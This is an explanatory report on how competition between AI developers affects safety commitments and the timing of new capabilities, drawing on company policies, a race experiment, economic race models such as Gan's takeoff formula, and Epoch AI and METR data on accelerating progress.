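Some companies account for competitors' influence in their written safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tests for and the safeguards that models with those abilities must have. OpenAI published a second version in April 2025, a few days after the Financial Times report, and o3 was the first model it launched under the new rules.

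The new version lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

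There is a sensible argument for such a clause. Suppose a rival sells a model that will explain to anyone how to make a dangerous virus. Strict filters on OpenAI's equally capable model would then prevent little harm, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. The filters would still annoy biologists with legitimate questions and drive customers away from OpenAI.

The argument is weaker if the second unsafe model adds to the danger, for example by being cheaper or easier to use. OpenAI would also be judging a question in which it has a financial interest. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the internal group that reviews safety results. One careless developer could trigger the clause even if all the others were careful. In 2025 xAI reported no outside testing before release, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found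 that xAI had no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

OpenAI's clause limits the damage by requiring a developer to stay at least somewhat safer than the rival that triggered it. If several developers adopted the clause, they couldn't keep undercutting one another's safeguards. But "somewhat safer" is a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. The clause also can't explain the short testing periods before o3's release, because it covers safeguards rather than the length of tests, and OpenAI adopted it after testers had already complained.

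Version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause when safety measures fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A lead matters because a developer that is a year ahead can stop for three months and still be first. One that is only a month ahead would lose its lead by pausing that long, and the rival would build the dangerous system anyway. Anthropic's condition follows this logic, but it makes the company least likely to pause when the race is closest. Two developers who are level and follow the same rule would both keep going, even if each would gladly stop as long as the other did.

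The two policies also affect different dates. OpenAI's clause mainly concerns safeguards on a model that already exists, so using it could shorten the release lag. Anthropic's old promise covered building stronger models as well as releasing them. Without that promise, Anthropic may release a model sooner and may also build the next one sooner.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause, but only if their main competitors also paused, under terms that everyone could verify.

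### An experiment on falling behind

Developers rarely explain how a rival's behaviour affected a safety decision, so researchers have tried to recreate the choice in an experiment. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played the head of a company racing against one other company.

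In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

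Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner, or for both players in a tie. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting data, that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but participants chose it 56% of the time in both groups. A 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, raised the figure to 64%. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

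The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected payoff over nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe, with a maximum risk of 60%.

| Player's choices | Points if nothing goes wrong | Chance of losing them | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 59 | 0% | 59 |
| Unsafe once, Safe eight times | 110.4 | 6.7% | 103 |
| Unsafe every time | 121.6 | 60% | 49 |

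Against a consistently careful rival, a single Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win at very little risk. This is still true with a maximum of 90%, where the same plan is worth about 99 points. A player facing such a rival should therefore choose Unsafe once whatever the maximum is, and a player who expects the rival to think the same way has a reason to choose it more often.

After the results refuted their main prediction, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

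Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival. If two reckless people are paired, each will often choose Unsafe after the other does, without either copying the other. When Fernández Domingos and Han used the type of analysis they had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

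The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only among pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. Even this result depends on adjusting for each player's first choice (p = 0.048 with the adjustment, 0.11 without). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many who choose it habitually.

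Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show that competition makes people less careful. Testing that would require comparing them with people who played alone, or comparing groups with different prizes for winning. The researchers also didn't assign the rivals' choices at random, and they warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

Companies differ from the participants in ways that could make them more or less careful. A company has billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds, and it has lawyers, regulators and a reputation to consider. It usually can't see how carefully its rivals test, whereas the participants saw each other's choices after every round. In the game an accident hurt only the player who caused it, but a dangerous AI system could hurt people who had no part in the race, which gives a company less reason to be careful than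 the participants had. An Unsafe choice in the game also both moved a player forward faster and increased the risk, so the results can't distinguish building a model sooner from testing a finished model less, which a real developer can do separately.

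## How competition could bring capabilities into existence earlier

Competition can make a capability exist earlier only by changing the research that leads to it. The usual argument is that a close rival gives a developer a reason to spend more on research, because a developer that comes second may lose customers, staff and investors to the winner. The extra money buys more researchers and computing power, which speeds up the research.

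Any of these steps can fail. A rival also makes a developer less likely to win, and investors may not want to fund a developer they expect to lose. Some of the extra money may only raise the price of the same chips and researchers. Research also has diminishing returns, partly because a developer that runs four experiments at once can't use the results of the first to design the second. Doubling the research budget therefore usually cuts the time needed by less than half.

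### Patent races

Economists have long studied models in which several firms try to make the same discovery and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each firm pays a sum at the start, and a larger sum gives it a higher chance of success in every later year. As more rivals enter, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because the firms' combined chance of success rises. Suppose two firms each succeed at a rate of 10% a year, so the average wait is five years. If a third firm enters and all three cut back to 9%, the average wait falls to about 3.7 years.

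Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins. Each firm then works harder when it has more rivals, because staying in the race is less valuable and the firm has more to gain by ending it quickly. AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs, since they commit to data centres years ahead but pay salaries every month. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, included both kinds of cost in one model and could not say in general whether more rivals make each firm do more or less research.

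Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition to discover something new increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition to sell existing products reduces it compared with a monopoly. AI developers compete in both ways, so a price war over today's chatbots could offset some of the effect of a race to build the next model.

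These models probably overstate how much an extra AI developer would speed up progress. They usually assume that each firm's luck is independent, so every new firm adds a separate chance of success. But developers that train similar systems in similar ways will tend to succeed or get stuck together, so a second one adds much less.

Past work doesn't count in the models either. A firm that has researched for ten years is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that started today with the same effort. Vickers says they are therefore not, strictly speaking, models of races. When he and Christopher Harris modelled races in which past work does count, a firm that was far enough ahead could make its rival give up, and then behaved as though the rival didn't exist. In his models with several stages of research, firms competed hardest when they were close together. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition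 in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a leader can sometimes keep rivals out altogether, but that vigorous competition can return if a follower is able to overtake. The number of AI developers may therefore matter less than how close the second is to the first. OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3 suggests that its managers thought Google could overtake them.

### AI race models with and without dates

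*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which doesn't include dates. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, for example, there is an 80% chance that the AI works and a 20% chance of disaster.

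Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 1, that no team knows anyone's capability, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of one half. With five, each chooses one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Every team cuts its safety by the same amount, so the most capable team wins, just as it would if all the teams were completely careful.

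*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Armstrong and colleagues for the argument that competition forces developers to give up safety for speed. In their model, speed only means scoring higher than the other teams. The model doesn't convert scores into time, so it shows how careful the winning team is but not when it wins.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the expected arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and safety work both lowers the chance of catastrophe and delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and total speed rises. As an invented example, suppose two firms with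 50 units of resources each would put 60% into speed, and four firms with 25 units each would put in 80%. The total devoted to speed would be 60 units with two firms and 80 with four.

All of that acceleration comes from moving resources away from safety, so it can't be large if developers spend little on safety to begin with. Assuming a fixed total also leaves out the new money that, in the usual argument, rivalry attracts. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat extra money separately and find that giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival date earlier.

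They also find that, once there are enough firms, each will keep racing even though it expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Competition could therefore bring forward a capability that none of the competitors wants.

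In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result for very dangerous technology. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate, and both face a risk of disaster whenever capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but they can't if it is high enough, because both then do better by slowing down. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, so two industries with the same technology and profits could reach a capability at different dates.

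### A formula for the arrival date

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect in months. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes both milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Each developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The research share is the fraction that goes to stronger models. Progress depends on how much computing power goes into that research, with diminishing returns, and on how good the current model is, because models help to build their successors. At the end of the period, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

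The number of months the period takes, T, depends on the research share, x:

**e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)**

Here x₀ and T₀ describe a reference case, in which a developer with a research share of 50% takes 18 months. The exponent ε determines how strongly returns diminish. Gan sets it to one half, so doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power. The growth rate of research capacity is γ. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so with ε at one half, research capacity doubles every twelve months, and e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12).

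In the reference case, 2^(18/12) is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. If the developer halves its research share to 25%, x₀/x is 2, and its square root is 1.41. Multiplying 1.41 by 1.83 and adding 1 gives 3.59, and 2^(T/12) equals 3.59 when T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds about four months. Raising the share to 95%, the maximum in the model after setting aside 5% for safety, reduces T to 14.6 months.

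| Research share | Who chooses it in Gan's model | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Four or five competing developers | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 50% | Three competing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | Nobody; the example above | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 11% | Two competing developers | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 7.7% | Developers under a common rule that may delay them by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
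| 0.33% | Three developers with no prize for being early | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.06% | Developers under a common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The dates change much less than the research shares. A developer that cuts research from 50% to 0.06% of its computing power, a reduction of more than 99.8%, takes less than four times as long because its total computing power keeps doubling. By month 69 that total is about 2,900 times what it was at the start, so 0.06% of it is more than three times what a racing developer used for research on the first day.

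The formula also limits how much sooner a fiercer race could produce new capabilities. Three developers that already use 50% of their computing power for research could save only 3.4 months by moving all the computing power that serves customers into research. Moving the 5% used for safety would save about two weeks. Under Gan's numbers, the mechanism described by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms gain speed by neglecting safety, would therefore hardly change the date, although it could make the result much more dangerous.

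### Why a common rule would take 69 months

In Gan's model, going slowly is valuable because safety research continues while developers wait. A year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. For three developers racing at 50%, one more month of delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. None of them takes the extra month, even though a catastrophe would destroy everything each of them hopes to gain.

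Gan explains this with a hurdle, meaning how much danger a month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. For each of N developers the hurdle is

**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

The first symbol, r, is the cost of waiting for income, 0.25% a month. It is multiplied by N, the number of developers, because a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own share of the danger. With three developers, this part of the hurdle is 0.75%.

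The rest of the hurdle comes from the competition to be first. Each month's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 1.08 (κ = 0.075), and the prize makes up half of what the developers stand to gain (π = 0.5). Together these add 7.5%, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3%. At the racing pace, a month of delay removes that same amount of danger, so the developers keep to that pace.

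A common rule sets the same research share for every developer. They all arrive together, so nobody loses the prize by waiting, and each month of delay reduces the hazard from all of them. The only remaining loss from waiting is 0.25% a month. The developers would therefore keep slowing down until another month removed just 0.25% of hazard, which happens at a research share of 0.06% and a takeoff period of 69 months.

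Setting N to 1 in the formula also leaves 0.25%, so a developer with no rivals would choose the same 69 months. In the model, competition therefore makes the capability exist 51 months earlier. Gan attributes the gap in the chance of catastrophe to two causes, the prize and each developer ignoring most of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes 91% of that gap, but removing it after the other cause closes 39%.

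The split is less lopsided when measured in months. Without the prize, developers would take 55 months. With the prize, but taking full account of the danger from their own research, they would choose a research share of 3.1%, which corresponds to about 37 months under the arrival formula. The prize therefore accounts for 37 of the 51 months if it is removed first and 32 if it is removed second.

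One careful developer acting alone does little to delay a capability. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and by the formula they reach the capability in about 20 months. That is two months later than in a full race, compared with 51 months later under a common rule. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed.

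Gan also finds that if all developers published every research finding immediately, they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But he assumes that the average of the developers' research shares sets the pace of the shared research, so three developers go no faster than one alone. In practice, sharing would save them from repeating one another's work. If it tripled their effective computing power and they kept their research shares at 50%, the formula would give 12.5 months instead of 18. Openness therefore delays a capability only if the weaker incentive slows research more than sharing speeds it up.

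### What the 51 months depend on

Gan's model takes the racing figures as inputs. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls them judgments. He assumes the 50% research share, the growth of computing power, the diminishing returns and the size of the prize. He then chooses κ, the reward for being early, so that three competing developers pick exactly 50%. The model is therefore not evidence that real competition produces a 50% research share.

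Nobody has measured κ, and the results are sensitive to it. If being early mattered half as much, the same three developers would choose a research share of 8% and take 29.4 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would choose the maximum share, 95%, and take 14.6 months.

The level of danger matters even more. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the common rule then sets a research share of 0.72%. At that share, the arrival formula gives about 48 months, so competition brings the capability forward by 30 months instead of 51. With no danger, competition doesn't bring the capability forward. A lone developer would have no reason to wait and would also choose a research share of 95%, because in this model it earns nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period.

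Competition in Gan's model therefore speeds up research only by stopping developers from being as cautious as they would like. The model doesn't include the usual argument that rivals attract investment nobody would otherwise have made. A real monopolist might also go slowly for other reasons, such as not wanting to replace a product that still sells well. Or it might do far more research than the 0.06% in Gan's model, because a better AI model would bring in more customers.

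The calibration also fails if the reference takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes three developers choose 50%. Delay gives developers more safety knowledge, but it also means they spend longer running dangerous models. A shorter takeoff period concentrates the same 75% risk into fewer months, so this drawback grows from 2.6% a month with an 18-month period to 6.4% with a 9-month one, while the benefit from extra safety knowledge stays at about 11%. A developer whose rivals chose 50% would then do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as possible.

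Developers still race when this happens. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075, developers facing a 9-month reference period choose a 95% research share and finish in seven months. With a 36-month period, they choose 33% and take 39 months. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the cost of waiting for income and the neglect of shared danger then push developers to a research share above 50% even without a prize.

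In the table above, adding developers speeds up the race, but that result depends on how the danger is divided among them. Gan's main version keeps the industry's total danger the same when another developer enters, so each developer is responsible for a smaller share and worries less about it. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive to hurry peaks at three developers, and a fourth makes everyone slightly slower.

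### If rivalry also adds computing power

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so competition can change how a developer divides its computing power but not how much it has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, makes the same assumption about growth in computing power. The assumption leaves out what may be the most important step, in which investors pay for more chips and data centres because developers are competing.

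The derivation of the arrival formula makes it possible to add that step. The takeoff period requires a fixed amount of accumulated research. A developer with a 50% research share and no growth in computing power would need 31.7 months to do it. With growth, the period ends when

**(e^(γT) − 1) / γ = 31.7**

and faster growth means a larger γ. The table keeps the research share at 50%, although developers might choose a different one if computing power grew at a different rate.

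| Time for computing power to double | Takeoff period |
|---|---|
| No growth | 31.7 months |
| 12 months | 22.5 months |
| 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 18 months |
| 4 months | 15.2 months |
| 3 months | 13.3 months |

If computing power would double only once a year without competition, the faster growth alone brings the capability forward by 4.5 months, slightly more than raising the research share from 25% to 50% does. If competition both speeds up growth and raises the research share, the period shrinks by almost 11 months, from 28.7 to 18.

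The 69-month takeoff period under the common rule would change too. Investors might not keep doubling data centres every six months for nearly six years while developers did almost no research. If a common rule also slowed the doubling to once a year, a research share of 0.06% would lengthen the takeoff period to about 115 months. Gan's 51-month gap would then understate the effect of competition, although developers who knew this might agree on a higher research share.

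The largest effect could come before the takeoff period begins. Gan's model starts when AI can already automate AI engineering, so it leaves out any earlier effect of competition. If competition had brought that starting point forward by two years, a takeoff period of the same length would also end two years sooner. The developers might also begin with more computing power. Doubling the initial amount has the same effect as doubling the research share, and shortens the period from 18 months to 14.4.

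All of this requires someone to make more chips and generate more electricity. If factories are already at full capacity, developers that bid against each other only divide up a fixed supply, and competition could make the capability exist later. Suppose one developer with all the chips and a 50% research share would take 18 months. Three developers with a third of the chips each would take 24.7 months at the same research share if they didn't share their findings. Even at a research share of 95%, the highest the model allows, they would take 20.7 months.

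This seems to contradict Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that dividing fixed resources among more firms raises their total speed. Total speed matters if success depends on luck, because three independent attempts are more likely to produce an early success than one. Gan's model doesn't include luck, so the date depends only on the fastest developer, and a developer with fewer chips is slower. Real AI research needs both large training runs and lucky ideas. Competition is more likely to make a capability exist earlier when the capability depends on finding the right idea than when it depends on gathering enough chips in one place.

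## Evidence on whether competition has moved capability dates

Researchers can't directly measure how much competition has changed when AI capabilities first existed, because nobody can rerun the years since ChatGPT with a single developer. They can put rough limits on the effect by looking at how much developers spend and whether progress has sped up, and by estimating how much time extra spending saves.

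ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the natural dividing line for a before-and-after comparison, but an imperfect one. OpenAI already had a capable rival in Google, which had announced LaMDA a year and a half earlier. Models that came out soon after ChatGPT also may not have been sped up by the rush that followed. OpenAI, for example, had finished training GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT's release.

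### Spending and computing power

OpenAI's spending on computing power rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI needed nearly $10 billion of hardware for the second phase of a single data centre, Colossus. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put the cost of all the AI training hardware in the United States at about $99 billion.

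Revenue from customers funds some AI development. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. A second successful developer therefore seems to have brought more money into the industry. The amount depends on how many of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI.

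Rising spending doesn't show that rivalry caused the rise. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the computing power that OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025, and finds that it grew by roughly the same percentage each year. If the competition that followed ChatGPT had sped up this growth, the yearly percentage should have risen after 2022, but it didn't obviously do so.

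This is weak evidence against a large effect. The series relies on tax filings, outside estimates and guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. Steady percentage growth also gets harder to pay for as the sums get larger. OpenAI might have had to slow down in 2023 if investors hadn't been afraid of missing out, so competition may have kept growth steady.

The compute used to train individual models doesn't follow the spending closely. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At that rate, a model trained two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used more than 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, but most of the best models from those years used less than three times as much.

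OpenAI probably used less computing power to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it used to train GPT-4.5, released that February. New post-training methods made this possible. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still match the more expensive model's performance.

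OpenAI could have applied those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training data and time. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have the time, because rivals were threatening its revenue and Anthropic's models were better at programming. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company. If it is right, competition led OpenAI to build GPT-5 sooner than it could have built a larger model, but also to put off the larger model, which might have been more capable.

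OpenAI's combined spending on computing power for experiments and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller training run doesn't mean that the company was doing less research. Most of its computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If competition sped up research in those years, it may have done so mainly by leading companies to spend more on experiments, which aren't counted in the size of training runs.

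xAI gives the clearest example of a company in a hurry to get hardware. It tried to work with a cloud provider to train its Grok 3 model, but then bought its own chips in order to train and release the model faster. It built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when a data centre of that kind typically takes one to two years. Without this, Grok 3 would probably have existed much later. But on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities Grok 3 scored 139, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142 in December 2024. By that measure, xAI brought forward its own capability date without changing the date on which anyone first had a model that good.

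### Faster progress since 2024

The index combines the results of many tests into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI finds that this trend also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. For the period since 2024, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days with its old set of tasks, or roughly tenfold growth in a year, and 89 days with a new set, or 17-fold growth. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions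 of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR chose.

The timing only partly supports the idea that competition caused the acceleration. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023. Almost a year later, at the height of the rush to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the best available models clearly did not jump immediately. Competition could still have had a delayed effect. Data centres take a year or two to build, so those that investors funded after ChatGPT would have started operating in late 2023 and 2024, just before or during the acceleration.

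Reasoning training explains the timing more directly. A developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and reinforces the chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation on four measures of progress. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score on several mathematics tests. Across these three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

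WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reasoning training on similar tasks. Extra money and staff would probably have sped up progress on most kinds of task, whereas reasoning training mainly helps where answers are easy to check. The results therefore fit reasoning training better than extra money and staff. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models existed, so it could easily have missed a change.

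Reasoning training and competition could both have contributed to the acceleration. The experiments that made reasoning training work cost money, and OpenAI might have funded fewer of them if it had been comfortably ahead. But crediting competition would require knowing when a developer without competitors would have found the same method, and the trend data doesn't show that.

The most recent acceleration seems to come instead from researchers using AI models to do AI research. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled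 in speed, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR regards this figure as very uncertain. If the speed of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. All other causes, including any increase in competitive pressure over that year, would together account for the remaining 20% of the increase.

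METR is confident, though, that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, whereas competition is supposed to speed up research mainly through investment in computing power. Anthropic's rivals may still have pushed it to speed up its adoption of AI tools or its development of the models that now help its researchers. But a company has good reason to use tools that make its staff more productive even if it has no rivals.

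The jump may have other explanations. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. A large part of the jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the model, Anthropic attributed the model's gains to human research and said it had checked this by interviewing the people involved. Anthropic probably also increased its training compute, according to the same analysis.

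Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Trends plotted by release date

Epoch AI's index dates each model by its release, so a change in the time between developing a model and releasing it can change the index's trend even if research continues at the same pace.

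Suppose a developer releases models seven months after finishing them at the start of a 24-month period, and one month after finishing them at the end. The first model released in the period was finished seven months before the period began, and the last was finished in month 23. The 24 months of releases therefore cover 30 months of development, and progress looks 25% faster even though the pace of development hasn't changed. If the lag instead grows from one month to seven, the same period covers only 18 months of development and progress looks 25% slower.

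Shorter release lags alone can't explain the acceleration of 2024. For steady research to look 90% faster over 24 months, the lag would have to shrink by almost 22 months, but GPT-4's lag was only seven months. Cutting that lag to zero would make progress look 29% faster over the same period.

A lag that first grew and then shrank could explain much more of the 90%. If it grew from zero to seven months over the two years before April 2024, the releases in those years would cover only 17 months of development. If it fell back to zero over the next two years, the releases in that period would cover 31 months, and progress would look 82% faster. The known lags don't fit such an extreme pattern, since OpenAI unveiled o3 more than two months before its release in April 2025. But a smaller rise and fall could still account for a noticeable part of the 90%.

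A change in the lag between when a capability exists and when it is released distorts measured progress more over shorter periods. Cutting the lag by six months makes progress look 25% faster over two years but 50% faster over one year, so a year of frequent launches during a price war or a "code red" is poor evidence about the pace of research. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, which Epoch AI addresses by filling in values between one record-setting model and the next. This doesn't correct for a change in the lag, because those models are still dated by their release.

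In 2026 the error may have gone the other way. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9 times, partly from models that Anthropic hadn't released, three of which had finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation was 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes these newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress before or after it, though the unreleased models make that hard to believe.

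### How much time computing power buys

Another approach is to calculate how much sooner a given sum of money would produce a particular model. Berg and Ho did this for a hypothetical national project in which the US government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share, about 0.8%, was worth about $244 billion a year when they wrote in July 2025.

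They estimated that three years of such spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Pooling the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway would allow a run about three times as large. Their overall estimate was a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about two years ahead of schedule. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but the gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 could supply that much.

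Half of this gain has little to do with spending. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the computing power under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it had, which would by itself make training runs possible about a year earlier. If the total number of chips is fixed, competition between American companies therefore delays the largest run by about a year, because it divides the chips among them. Competition speeds up the largest run only if it attracts enough extra investment to more than offset this delay.

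Competition between countries could have the opposite effect by giving a government a reason to start such a project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho don't predict the project will happen. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that heavy buying would raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before training a model a thousand times larger.

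Two years' worth of extra computing power is also not the same as two years' progress in capability, because models improve through better algorithms as well. Whitfill and colleagues provide a way to convert one into the other. In their model, the time horizon depends on

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

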